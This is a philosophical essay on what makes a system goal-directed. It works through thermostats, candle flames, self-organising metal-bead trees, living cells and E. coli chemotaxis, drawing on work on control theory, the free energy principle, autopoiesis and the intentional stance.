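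Nagel's own proposal was subtler. In a Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. Nagel points out that no law of nature connects the spread of the arms to the speed of the engine. They are connected only because someone has attached the arms to the engine, and only while the arms stay attached. Bedau replies that the marble also returns to the centre only because of how the system is put together, and stops if someone breaks the bowl.

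Bedau's reply shows that this condition does not exclude the marble, but it omits a real difference. If an electrician cuts the wire between a thermostat and its heater, the coil will still bend with the temperature and the heater will still heat, but the room will no longer stay at 20 °C. The bucket has no such wire to cut, because the melting ice both responds to the warmth and absorbs it. Because a thermostat has a separate signal, its target can be changed without changing anything else. It remains to be shown that this difference in mechanism matters to having a goal.

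Some later work keeps Nagel's two features but drops the search for a sharp boundary. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree with partly independent components. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) also takes persistence and plasticity as the features all goal-directed things share, and says that goal-directedness requires no intentionality. On this view the marble might rank low, but the bucket of ice would presumably rank higher, which suggests that the scale measures how well a system holds a state, not whether that state is its goal. Tugby, in *The property of goal‐directedness*, finds it hard to restate the account in terms of what a system would do in other circumstances without circularity, triviality or counterexamples.

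### Who benefits from the set point?

According to Bedau, the marble's movement is not goal-directed because it lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything. To test this, Bedau imagines a creature with a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance. The marble rolls exactly as before, but its rolling now serves the creature and is part of a goal-directed system. If Bedau is right, we could not tell whether the marble's movements were goal-directed from a description of those movements alone.

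This diagnosis fits the thermostat, but the people who use it are the ones who benefit. They prefer to be warm, and they or the manufacturer chose the range of the dial. If someone turns the dial to 30 °C, the thermostat works towards 30 °C, and nothing in it favours the old temperature. A thermostat that switched the heater on when the room was hot would be faulty only in relation to what people wanted from it.

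A system can have a goal of its own even if someone else set the target. People sometimes adopt the goals their parents or employers give them. The better objection to saying that a thermostat has a goal is that no setting is good or bad for it. It works as well in a room at 12 °C as in one at 20 °C, and it isn't harmed if the heater breaks down and the people in the room get cold.

Value may not be the whole answer either. A moth that circles a lamp until it dies does not benefit from doing so, though its flight looks as directed as the woodpecker's search. Bedau claims only that value is "at least part" of what equilibrium systems lack, and could reply that the moth's way of steering usually benefits it. Value does not involve foresight, so for Bedau a system confined to the present could have a goal if its behaviour benefited something or someone.

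### Does it help to call it inference?

In the terms of the free energy principle, the thermostat "predicts" that the room will be at 20 °C, and the heater makes the prediction come true. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes, who has designed control systems, argues that this description adds confusion and no insight. He asks what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, if the heater could come on only once an hour, or if two thermostats controlled one heater through an AND gate or an OR gate.

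These questions are easy to answer in terms of feedback. A sticky spring makes the temperature swing more widely, and limiting the heater to one start an hour probably makes it swing more widely still. Suppose the two thermostats are set to 18 °C and 21 °C. With an AND gate, the heater runs only when both call for heat, so the room stays near 18 °C. With an OR gate, either can start the heater, so the room stays near 21 °C. We have to work through the wiring before we can say whether the pair "predicts" 18 °C or 21 °C.

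Byrnes also distinguishes explicit from implicit prediction. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather produces a signal now that is meant to match a different signal later, whereas a thermostat does not. He argues that saying both predict hides the human cortex's special ability to build predictive models and use them to plan. This complaint is close to Friston's own emphasis on temporal depth, although the two disagree about whether the theory is useful.

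*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, published in March 2023, defends the theory. It argues that control theory suits systems that engineers have designed, but may be a very incomplete guide to brains and other systems that grow or learn. It describes the principle as a general framework that nobody should expect to replace the specialised theories it connects, and objects that Byrnes never defines "explicit" and "implicit".

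That last complaint is too harsh, because a signal optimised to approximate a later signal is a workable definition of explicit prediction. The defence of the framework concerns brains, so it largely doesn't address Byrnes's claim about thermostats. One concession in the reply is that the free energy principle may not be a theory of agency at all. In the version discussed there, a system's internal states carry beliefs about what is happening outside over the same period. Only active inference adds beliefs about the future, and goals are beliefs of that kind, according to the reply. By this standard a thermostat has no goals, even if we can justifiably describe it as making inferences.

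### The intentional stance

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, summarise Daniel Dennett's account of when it is useful to treat a system such as a thermostat as if it had a goal. In the physical stance, we predict a system's behaviour from the laws that govern its physical parts. In the intentional stance, we ignore those parts and ask what a rational agent with beliefs and desires would do, which is justified if it gives better predictions than the physical stance. The design stance lies between the two and relies on what the system is supposed to do.

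It is much easier to predict a chess program by assuming that it wants to win than by following the currents in its circuits. Similarly, we can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heater more easily by saying "it wants 20 °C and believes that the room is at 17 °C" than by calculating the forces in its coil. But "it switches the heater on below 20 °C" is just as accurate and needs neither a belief nor a desire. That description takes the design stance, which Biehl and Virgo set aside, and without it a thermostat looks more like an agent.

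Biehl and Virgo test whether an interpretation of a machine is consistent. The interpretation assigns a belief about a hidden world to each of the machine's internal states. When the machine receives an input and changes state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule would give. The machine's actions must also be the best ones, given those beliefs and a goal. A machine that meets these conditions can be interpreted as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical problem in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of its world. The attributed world need not resemble the real one. Biehl and Virgo note that even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing a hidden world, though those "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

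### Attributing goals from behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, go further and ignore internal states altogether. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action at each step, given only earlier inputs and actions. After each step the system has, in effect, a new policy for the remaining steps.

The observer then imagines a "teleo-environment" for the system. Like an ordinary environment, it takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings, but at each step it also signals success or lack of success. The system never receives this signal. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to achieve success at least once. If the system's policy is optimal, the observer may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that kind of success.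 The teleo-environment contains both the belief and the goal, which McGregor and colleagues say cannot easily be separated.

For a thermostat with two states, suppose that each minute the sensor reads "cold" or "warm" and the heater is on or off. The heater runs in the minute after a "cold" reading and stays off in the minute after a "warm" one. Several goals fit this rule:

- It wants a visitor to be comfortable. It believes that the weather makes each reading "cold" or "warm" at random, that heat makes a cold room comfortable and that it makes a warm one stuffy. The visitor will come once, unseen, with a 10% chance in each minute until she does. The rule guarantees her comfort whenever she comes.
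- It wants her to find the room as warm as possible. It believes that heating a cold room works nine times out of ten, and that a warm room left alone stays warm nine times out of ten. But it also believes that heating a warm room will blow a fuse and leave the room cold for good.
- It wants to inform a neighbour, who will glance at the chimney once at an unpredictable time and take smoke to mean that the last reading was "cold".
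- It wants only to follow its rule. It believes that each minute brings a 50% chance of success as long as it has never broken the rule, and none after that.
- It wants something that never happens whatever it does.

The thermostat is optimal in every case. The first two attributions differ over whether it likes warmth without limit, but a belief about a fuse compensates for this difference. The visitor and neighbour stories give exactly the same teleo-environment if they have the same random readings and the same chance of a visit or a glance. A teleo-environment records only actions, readings and success, so the formalism cannot distinguish heating a room from reporting on it.

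The last item is why every system has some interpretation. If success is impossible, all policies are equally good, so any system is optimal, even a rock or a random number generator. McGregor and colleagues call such interpretations trivial. A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one, so that the teleo-environment determines exactly what the system will do.

They prove that the systems which meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its probability of success is an average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, each policy in it must be equally good, so the mixture is not the only optimal policy. Conversely, any deterministic system is the only optimal one in a world built like the rule-follower's. If the readings come up at random, the thermostat is certain to succeed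 eventually, while a system that might ever break the rule risks failing forever. The same construction works for a light that blinks once a second, so being uniquely optimal for some goal is not evidence that a system is an agent.

The result assumes that a system could in principle follow any policy. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that the result can change when memory is limited. For example, a driver must turn off at the second of two identical junctions but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns, or never does, she will fail. If she tosses a coin at each junction, she has a one in four chance of success, which is the best a driver without memory can do. So a random policy can be uniquely optimal among those a limited system can follow.

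### How attributed beliefs change

If a belief is permissible now, there should be a permissible belief to replace it after the system's next reading. McGregor and colleagues prove that there is when memory is unlimited, but the update differs from ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Besides using the readings and actions, it assumes that success has not yet happened, even though the system cannot know this and success may already have happened. They call this "value-laden filtering".

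The reason is that only one success counts. In their example, a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step and moving to world X, where it would need action A to succeed again. Otherwise it moves to world Y, where it needs action B. It cannot tell which world it is in. X is much more probable, but in X it has already succeeded and has nothing left to gain, so it should always choose B, as if it were certain of being in Y.

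Suppose the thermostat wants its visitor to be comfortable. After an hour, ordinary Bayesian reasoning puts the chance that she has still not come at less than 1 in 500. Under value-laden filtering, the thermostat is certain that she has not come, because if she had, it would have succeeded. Both beliefs are permissible because she comes only once and the same actions are optimal under either belief. Nothing inside the thermostat corresponds to the difference between them. After an hour of readings, its coil and switch are in the same state as after the first minute, if the reading is the same.

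The formalism is therefore a poor guide to temporal depth. It attributes to the thermostat a concern with whether success will ever occur, in a world that may run forever, although the device responds only to the last reading. It would permit the same attributions for a planner that compared possible futures and a switch that happened to give the same outputs. If having a goal depends on an internal model of the future, as Friston holds, this kind of attribution cannot show whether a system has a goal.

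### Can behaviour separate agents from devices?

McGregor and colleagues contrast their work with *Agents and Devices*, a 2018 paper in which Orseau and two co-authors try to distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour. Orseau and colleagues start with defined classes of agents and other systems, then use Bayesian reasoning to judge which explains the behaviour better and to infer an agent's goals. McGregor and colleagues doubt that behaviour can separate the two in principle, because every deterministic system is the best possible agent for some goal.

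A simple calculation, much cruder than a real method of this kind, shows what the disagreement depends on. A device could respond to "cold" and "warm" readings by any of four deterministic rules. Suppose these rules are equally likely, and that an agent is equally likely to have either of two goals, only one of which leads to the thermostat's rule. Agents then follow that rule half the time and devices a quarter of the time, so an observer who starts with even odds and sees the rule in operation should assign a probability of 2/3 to the system being an agent. If an agent could have any of eight equally likely goals, and still only one led to this rule, the probability would fall to 1/3.

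The verdict changes with the list of goals, even though the behaviour is the same in both calculations. A sensible list would exclude the goal of following exactly this rule, which McGregor and colleagues suspect would rarely help to explain a real agent. But they have no measure of which attributions are better, which they call a major gap in their theory. Orseau and colleagues can say which description the evidence favours once someone has supplied the classes, but they cannot use the same evidence to show that the classes are right, or that a system classed as an agent has a goal in any further sense. McGregor and colleagues can show that a goal is consistent with a system's behaviour, and they deliberately remain neutral on whether true agency requires more.

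Other measures depend on similar choices. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues define a system's goal-directedness relative to a known utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), a class of such functions or a set of variables. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals in a system's internal states. According to Suppes, Nagel pointed out in 1961 that people once thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and left open whether the current distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

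Still, a thermostat's internal states contain something that its behaviour alone leaves uncertain. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes examining how a system represents and uses its goal. Suppose a thermostat's dial is set to 20 °C while the room is at 17 °C. If someone changes only the dial, the heater's behaviour changes to match. The tea and the bucket of ice have no such setting, and it resembles a representation of a temperature the room has not yet reached.

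A thermostat set to 20 °C does not represent that temperature as the result of heating. It has a target and a reading but no estimate of what its heater does, so an experimenter has no such estimate to change. If an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake and the room is below 20 °C, it will keep the air conditioner running as the room gets colder, whereas a person who knew about the mistake would turn it off.

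## A candle flame and a living cell: maintaining oneself

If the heater breaks, a thermostat can no longer control the temperature, but it remains intact. A candle flame, by contrast, goes out unless its burning keeps supplying it with fuel and oxygen. Its heat melts wax at the top of the candle, and the liquid wax climbs the wick. Near the flame the wax vaporises and burns, releasing the heat that melts more wax. The hot gas also rises and draws in fresh air at the base, which supplies oxygen.

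A toy equation shows how this differs from the cooling of tea. Let x be the size of the flame, where 0 means out and 1 means fully alight, and suppose that

dx/dt = x(x − a)(1 − x)

with a between 0 and 1. A flame larger than a grows back to full size, because it gives off enough heat to vaporise the wax it needs. A smaller flame dies out. If a is 0.3, a gust that shrinks the flame to 0.5 does no lasting damage, but a gust that shrinks it to 0.2 puts it out. In air with less oxygen, a might rise to 0.6, and then either gust would put it out.

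The tea has one attractor, while the flame has two (burning and being out), since a candle that has gone out stays out. Nothing in the equation makes burning better than being out. If burning is better for the flame, that must be because the flame no longer exists once the candle is out.

### What a cell adds

A living cell also takes in fuel to keep a cycle going, but its cycle makes the machinery that runs it. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up a cell's chemical reactions, turn food into energy and building materials. The cell uses these to build new enzymes and repair its membrane, which stops the enzymes and materials from drifting apart. A flame slowly burns away its wick and does nothing to repair it.

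In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". As Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer restate the definition in *Laying down a forking path*, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. Those components must continually regenerate the network that produces them (self-production) and make the system a distinct unit in the space where the processes happen (self-distinction). A crystal growing in a supersaturated solution organises itself, holds together and persists, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't regenerate the processes that formed it.

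A flame is harder to classify than a crystal. It continually renews the conditions for its burning and maintains an edge where the vapour meets the air. It does not meet the definition if the wick and the wax count as components, because it makes neither.

Di Paolo and his co-authors belong to the enactive school, which grew out of the theory of autopoiesis and holds that mind arises from an organism's activity in its surroundings. They also use a broader concept, operational closure, which describes a network where each process enables at least one other process in the network and depends on at least one. The network is precarious if its processes would run down without this mutual support. The flame seems to fit this description. Melting enables the wax to climb, climbing enables it to vaporise, vapour enables burning, and burning enables melting.

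Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, finds operational closure too weak for a similar reason. She prefers "closure of constraints", an idea from theoretical biology. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy and survives the flow long enough to keep channelling it. The wick constrains the wax, and a membrane constrains the chemicals in a cell. A system has closure of constraints if the flows that its constraints channel also rebuild those constraints, which is true of a cell but not of a candle.

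### A stake in what happens

Unlike a stone, which persists by keeping its matter, an organism persists only by replacing its matter. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that an organism is therefore concerned with its own existence. It has to keep acting to survive, and it may fail, so events can go well or badly for it. Jonas's argument does not require the organism to model the future.

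Maturana and Varela at first held that living systems have no purposes, and that purposes belong only to an observer's description of those systems. Varela later moved towards Jonas's view. He pointed out that sugar is just one molecule among others until there is a bacterium whose metabolism makes it food.

Autopoiesis alone is not enough for this, because a system either has it or lacks it. A starving cell is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies, so the definition doesn't distinguish better living states from worse ones. In 2005 Di Paolo added a further condition, adaptivity, to make that distinction. According to the definition quoted in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), an adaptive system can regulate its states and its relation to its environment when it is close to the limit of what it can survive. It distinguishes changes that bring it closer to the limit from those that move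 it away, and it acts to slow or reverse the dangerous ones.

Suppose two cells each have an energy reserve of 50 and die if it drops to 20. One cell's reserve is falling by 5 a minute, so it has six minutes left, while the other's is rising. A controller that responded only to the level would treat the two cells alike, but an adaptive cell responds to the fall. It can do this without forecasting, by comparing its reserve now with its reserve a moment ago. Engineers build controllers that do the same. A thermostat of this type would start the heater early in a room that was cooling fast, without predicting the heater's effect.

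So adaptivity needs a short memory but little or no temporal depth. The cell differs from the improved thermostat because it falls apart below its limit, a reserve of 20, while a cold room does not destroy the thermostat. The flame has a limit too, but it isn't adaptive. In the toy equation, a flame at 0.5 grows back, but nothing in it responds to how close it is to going out. A real flame does not save wax when the candle is nearly finished.

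### Metal beads that move towards more current

Some electrical systems are also near this border. Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015), in *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 mm across, into a dish of viscous oil. One electrode hung about 4 cm above the oil, and a metal ring in the dish served as the other. They applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts, which drove currents of 25 to 100 millionths of an amp. The beads moved outwards from the centre and linked into strings. When one string touched the ring, a branching "tree" formed, and its branches swayed from side to side.

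Kondepudi and his co-authors tracked the rate at which the system produced entropy, which is the voltage times the current divided by the temperature:

Σ = VI/T

At 26,000 volts, 50 millionths of an amp and 293 kelvin (20 °C), for example, the system turns 1.3 joules of electrical energy into heat each second, and Σ is 4.4 millijoules per kelvin per second. The voltage and temperature hardly changed during a trial, so Σ rose and fell with the current. Σ jumped when a tree formed and reached almost the same value in every trial at a given voltage, although the trees had very different shapes.

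With the upper electrode off centre, the tree drew more current at some parts of the ring than at others. Two plastic gates kept an unbranched tree in a region where it drew less current, and it wandered from one gate to the other. When the experimenters opened a gate, it moved to a region where it drew more. Tilting the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds shifted the tree away, but it went back. When they coated part of the ring with a high-resistance material, the tree approached the coating and then retreated. The trees also recovered from damage. Severed beads rejoined the tree, sometimes in a new arrangement, and Σ returned to its earlier value.

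Kondepudi and colleagues call this "energy-seeking" and describe it as end-directed evolution towards higher entropy production. They have a good case in the sense of end-directedness used so far, because the tree reaches a similar end from many starting points and after several kinds of disturbance. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020) go further in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, writing that the trees forage and that a tree's function is intrinsic to it, whereas a machine gets its function from whoever designs or uses it. *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* also credits the trees with a basic form of self-preservation.

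The tree depends on its own activity, because it disintegrates when the voltage is switched off. In that respect it is more like the flame than the thermostat. But the tree only arranges its beads and doesn't make them, so they stay intact and will form another tree if someone restores the voltage a week later.

There is also more than one way to describe what the tree approaches. Earlier experimenters, who used hundreds of smaller beads that settled into fixed patterns, described the change as a move towards *minimum* dissipation. A fall in electrical resistance can fit both descriptions, because it raises dissipation when the voltage is fixed (V²/R) and lowers it when the current is fixed (I²R). Kondepudi and his co-authors accept that they could have used current or resistance as their measure, and say that no existing theory explains why the system behaves as it does. In *Oscillatory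 dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019) reproduced the swaying of similar trees with a model of the electromagnetic forces. The model does not cover the search for current, but it suggests that ordinary forces may be enough to explain that as well.

"Feeding" can also be a misleading word for higher entropy production. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) reports experiments in which silver particles in a liquid assemble into a conducting bridge between two electrodes. Two samples compete in the sense that, when they share a supply, a bridge in one lowers the voltage across both. One test used a single sample in series with a 500,000-ohm resistor and an 80-volt supply. If the sample's resistance fell from 10 million ohms to 10,000, dissipation in the whole circuit would rise from 0.6 to 12.5 milliwatts,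 but dissipation in the sample would fall from 0.58 to 0.25 milliwatts, because the resistor would then release nearly all the heat. The bridge would raise the circuit's entropy production while taking in less energy itself.

Living things often need to limit their dissipation. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, point out that an organism that released its energy as fast as possible would die as fast as possible. A hibernating hedgehog, for example, survives the winter by using less energy. They add that if a system's end is just to produce entropy, calling it an end adds nothing to the physical explanation. Their own proposal, that end-directedness shows up as extra unpredictability in the body, is much more speculative.

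### Nave's case against the free energy principle

Kathryn Nave's thesis opens with the control centre of Britain's electricity network, which keeps the power lines at 400,000 volts. When demand rises, the centre can order a hydroelectric station in Wales to release water from a mountain reservoir. It also uses AI to forecast demand and the weather. The centre depends partly on its own success, because its backup generators would eventually run out in a long blackout.

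In Nave's view, the free energy principle cannot explain why a bacterium has purposes of its own and the control centre has none. The principle treats survival as stability under disturbance, which a pendulum that swings back to rest also has. Its supporters can say that talk of purposes is only a useful way of describing things, but then an organism's purposes are no more real than a pendulum's. Or they can attribute purposes to everything stable, which Nave calls "mathematically-motivated animism".

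For Nave, the difference is what happens when the power stops. The centre's wires and chips remain intact, and it can carry on when the supply returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane decay unless its metabolism keeps replacing them, so after a while the cell cannot be restarted. Organisms also change what they can do, in ways nobody could have listed in advance. For both reasons, she denies that a fixed set of parts and rules can define a living thing. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, defend a similar view, in which partial disorganisation allows an organism to reorganise in new ways.

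In her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave develops this into an extended critique of the claim that a living system survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. In a 2026 interview on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 242 Kathryn Nave*), she adds that the parts of an organism need each other from the start, whereas an engineer can build a machine one part at a time.

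The control centre in her example forecasts what will happen and acts in advance, yet she says it does not care whether the lights stay on. A bacterium that forecast nothing would still have its own existence as a goal. If she is right, predicting the future is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a goal.

The replacement of matter is not enough to support this argument. A whirlpool keeps its shape while its water changes, and a statistical description can follow the shape without tracking the water. Irreversible decay isn't decisive either. Laboratories freeze bacteria for years, and many start to grow again once thawed, much as the control centre would restart after a power cut. Nave could answer that freezing stops the decay along with the metabolism. But if engineers rebuilt the centre with wires that crumbled after an hour without current, it would be more fragile, and it is hard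 to see why it would begin to care about the supply. Closure of constraints, the part of Nave's account that most distinguishes a cell from a machine, would also require the centre to make its own wires.

### Steady states and histories

Di Paolo and colleagues examine the related claim that the free energy principle already contains the theory of autopoiesis. They argue that Friston and others have confused autopoiesis with holding together and persisting, which a crystal also does. Friston's derivation assumes that the system has a boundary, so no process has to produce it. They note that Friston conceded in 2013 that low entropy alone does not distinguish an organism from a petrified stone.

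They also deny that a Markov blanket is the same thing as operational closure. A blanket requires that outside events affect the inside only through the boundary, which operational closure does not require. Gravity and ionising radiation act directly on the interior of a cell, and a virus can enter without destroying the cell's organisation. The network makes the cell's membrane. In many bacteria it also makes molecules that defend against viruses, and these molecules help keep the bacterium distinct from its surroundings without forming a boundary.

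Their deepest objection concerns history. The versions of the principle they discuss assume that a system settles into a fixed long-run distribution of states, so the effect of its starting state eventually fades. Two cups of tea that start at 80 °C and 5 °C and follow the cooling law used earlier differ by only 0.2 degrees after two hours. An infant who learns to walk does not settle in this way. Her body, her skills and the parts of the house she can reach all change, and the variables that described her crawling may not be the right ones for her walking. The enactive approach is about such transitions, so Di Paolo and his co-authors consider the two theories incompatible as they stand, though they do not claim to have proved that no future version could reconcile them.

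A steady state may still reasonably approximate an adult's body temperature over an afternoon, and they allow that some situations are roughly stationary. The objection is strongest against the claim that one unchanging distribution defines an organism throughout its life.

### Replies from defenders

One reply is to accept that the principle applies to pendulums. In *The Physics of Survival*, Maxwell Ramstead, who has developed the theory with Friston, compares the principle to the second law of thermodynamics and says it generalises that law to open systems. Nobody faults the second law for failing to distinguish a cow from a steam engine. This is a fair defence of the principle as physics, but something else must then explain why the cow has goals and the engine has none. Nave's complaint was that the principle does not explain this.

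*The Problem of Meaning* tries to draw the missing distinction using active inference itself. Two pendulums that synchronise show "mere" active inference. A theorist can describe each as inferring the state of the other, but neither can change its relation to its surroundings. A system shows "adaptive" active inference if it selects actions based on the free energy it expects them to produce. The paper's example of an adaptive system is a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food.

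This does separate bacteria from pendulums by temporal depth. But a simulated bacterium has foresight and nothing at stake, because it has no membrane to lose and its program can stop overnight and resume in the morning. A simple living cell may have a great deal at stake without any foresight. *The Problem of Meaning* partly concedes this when it says that the free energy principle needs enactive theory to account for meaning, and that enactive theory needs the principle for its formal models.

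To account for history, the paper argues that some systems are metastable, meaning they move among temporary patterns and never settle in any. Such systems can show lasting effects of their past. The paper notes that the models needed to support this answer had not yet been built in 2022.

*The Idealized Mind* (2025) prompted a more recent exchange, involving Friston, about whether the principle idealises the brain. *Response to Karl Friston*, a reply by the book's author, refers to a version of the principle that concerns "paths of least action", roughly the most probable courses a system can take. A claim about paths need not assume a settled distribution, so this version may escape part of the objection from history. But each path still runs through a fixed set of variables, and Nave's objection is that organisms acquire new ones. The exchange does not discuss Nave's book, which she said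 in the July 2026 interview had not yet led to any angry confrontations.

### Needing and wanting

A flame needs oxygen in the sense that it goes out without any, just as a hurricane needs warm water and a queue needs people. If a need of this kind were a preference, almost anything that can come to an end would have preferences. A preference also has to guide behaviour. A grass fire's need for fuel does not guide where it spreads, even though it spreads into dry grass and stops at a road, rather as the tree of beads retreats from the coated part of the ring. The fire heats whatever is next to it, whether it is raging or almost out. Lowering the voltage until the tree of beads was close to falling apart would test whether the tree's need guides its behaviour. If the tree then behaved in a new way that kept it together, it would have something like adaptivity.

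Even in people, needs and wants can differ. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide in the blood and much less on oxygen, so passengers in an aircraft that slowly loses pressure can feel well, even cheerful, and have no urge to get more oxygen while they run dangerously short of it. Smokers, by contrast, want cigarettes they don't need. *The Problem of Meaning* accommodates smoking by extending self-maintenance to habits, which can sustain themselves and have norms of their own. But the habit needs the next cigarette in order to continue, while the smoker is the one who wants it.

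The adaptive cell has a better claim to having preferences than the flame, because its behaviour depends on whether its condition is getting better or worse, and it acts to stop a decline. In the broad sense of "preference" used so far, the cell arguably prefers a full reserve to an empty one, though it does not represent a future meal. This preference is limited, since the cell cannot weigh a small meal now against a larger one later and does not represent a goal.

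It is also doubtful that everything in an organism serves its survival. An organism must be alive to prefer anything, but it doesn't follow that all its preferences are for staying alive. A Pacific salmon stops eating when it returns to its river, uses up its reserves on the journey upstream, spawns and dies. By the standard of self-maintenance, its body is failing, and a salmon that stayed at sea and lived longer would be doing better, even if it left no young.

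## A bacterium: ends fixed by natural selection

A salmon that dies after spawning has succeeded by the standard of natural selection. Its ancestors spent their reserves on producing young, which inherited the tendency to do the same. Selection can therefore give behaviour an end other than survival, even in organisms far simpler than a fish. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has no nervous system, but it swims towards food. Biologists call this chemotaxis and understand its molecular mechanism in great detail.

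### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight stiff, corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, the flagella form a bundle when they turn anticlockwise and drive the cell forwards in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, they fly apart and the cell "tumbles" on the spot, so its next run points in a new direction. Runs last about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second. Even without tumbling, the cell could not hold a course for long, because jostling by water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

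*E. coli* moves towards food by changing when it tumbles, because it cannot steer. It tumbles later when it is swimming towards a higher concentration of an attractant (a chemical it swims towards), so those runs last longer. Suppose a cell swims back and forth along a line at 30 micrometres a second. Its runs up the gradient last 1.2 seconds and its runs down last 1 second, and after each tumble of 0.1 seconds it is equally likely to face either way. One run in each direction takes it 36 micrometres up and 30 down, a net gain of 6 micrometres in 2.4 seconds. In ten minutes it climbs 1.5 millimetres on average, about 750 times its own length.

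To do this, the cell must detect whether conditions are improving during a run. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that it could hardly do so by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. In a gradient that extends over a couple of centimetres, these differ by about one part in 10,000. At a low concentration to which bacteria still respond, a small volume near one end contains only about 60 molecules of attractant, and that number varies by chance by about 8, far more than the difference between the ends. The alternative is to compare the current concentration with the concentration a little earlier.

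Macnab and Koshland tested this on *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*. They mixed a culture with another solution in about a fifth of a second, moving the cells from one uniform concentration of the amino acid serine to another. The gradient was gone before anyone observed the cells, so a cell that compared the concentrations at its two ends would have swum normally. But after a rise from zero to 0.76 millimoles per litre, the cells swam unusually smoothly. After some increases, they took as long as five minutes to return to normal. After a fall from 1 to 0.24, they tumbled often and turned erratically for up to 12 seconds. Two observers who did not know which change the cells had undergone identified it correctly in all 15 cases. Cells kept at a steady concentration anywhere in this range swam normally, so the abnormal swimming depended on the earlier concentration.

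*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports how far back the comparison extends in *E. coli*. The cells weight the past second positively and the three seconds before it negatively, and respond to the difference. To simplify the real curve, suppose the weights are even within each period. If the concentration over the last four seconds was 97, 98, 99 and then 100, the result is 100 minus the average of the earlier three, which is +2, and the cell keeps running. If the readings were 103, 102, 101 and 100, the result is −2 and the cell tumbles sooner, even though the latest reading is the same.

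### How a cell stores the recent past

The attractant binds to receptors that span the cell's membrane. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how this binding affects the flagella. Binding makes an enzyme called CheA less active. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, and CheY with phosphate attached (CheY-P) makes the flagella turn clockwise. More attractant therefore means less CheY-P and a longer run. All this happens in under a second.

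A slower process then cancels the effect. The enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. After a rise in attractant, the receptors gain methyl groups until CheA is as active as it was before. Binding reflects the current concentration, methylation reflects the concentration some seconds ago, and CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured an adaptation time of 7.4 seconds for small changes in the attractant aspartate. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* gives a time of around ten minutes for a very large dose. Mutants without working CheR and CheB still respond to the concentration over the past second, but they do not subtract the concentration over the three seconds before that. After small steps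 in concentration, they did not adapt for as long as 12 seconds.

*Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* notes that when adaptation is perfect, the response depends only on differences in concentration, not on its level. A cell that adapts perfectly therefore tumbles as often in a uniform solution rich in aspartate as in a poor one. Adaptation to some attractants, including serine, is less exact. Nothing in this part of the bacterium sets a target concentration the way a thermostat's dial sets a target temperature. If the cell has a preference in the broad sense, it is for more attractant than there was a few seconds ago.

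### Is this prediction?

Tjalma and ten Wolde (2024), in *Predicting concentration changes via discrete sampling*, describe chemotaxis as prediction because the upcoming change in concentration is what matters to the cell. They calculate the best adaptation time as a compromise between comparing concentrations over a very short period, which picks up mostly noise, and over a long period, which gives outdated information. They also find that if the upcoming change depends on the past only through the current change, the best adaptation time doesn't depend on how far ahead the prediction reaches.

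That result counts against reading much foresight into the word. A cell designed to estimate the present trend would have the same adaptation time as one designed to predict the trend some seconds ahead, and an observer could describe either cell in either way. Mattingly and colleagues identify the current rate of change of the logarithm of concentration as the quantity that matters for climbing. In a gradient a centimetre long, a typical cell gets only about 0.01 bits of information per second about this quantity, so it needs about 100 seconds to gather one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

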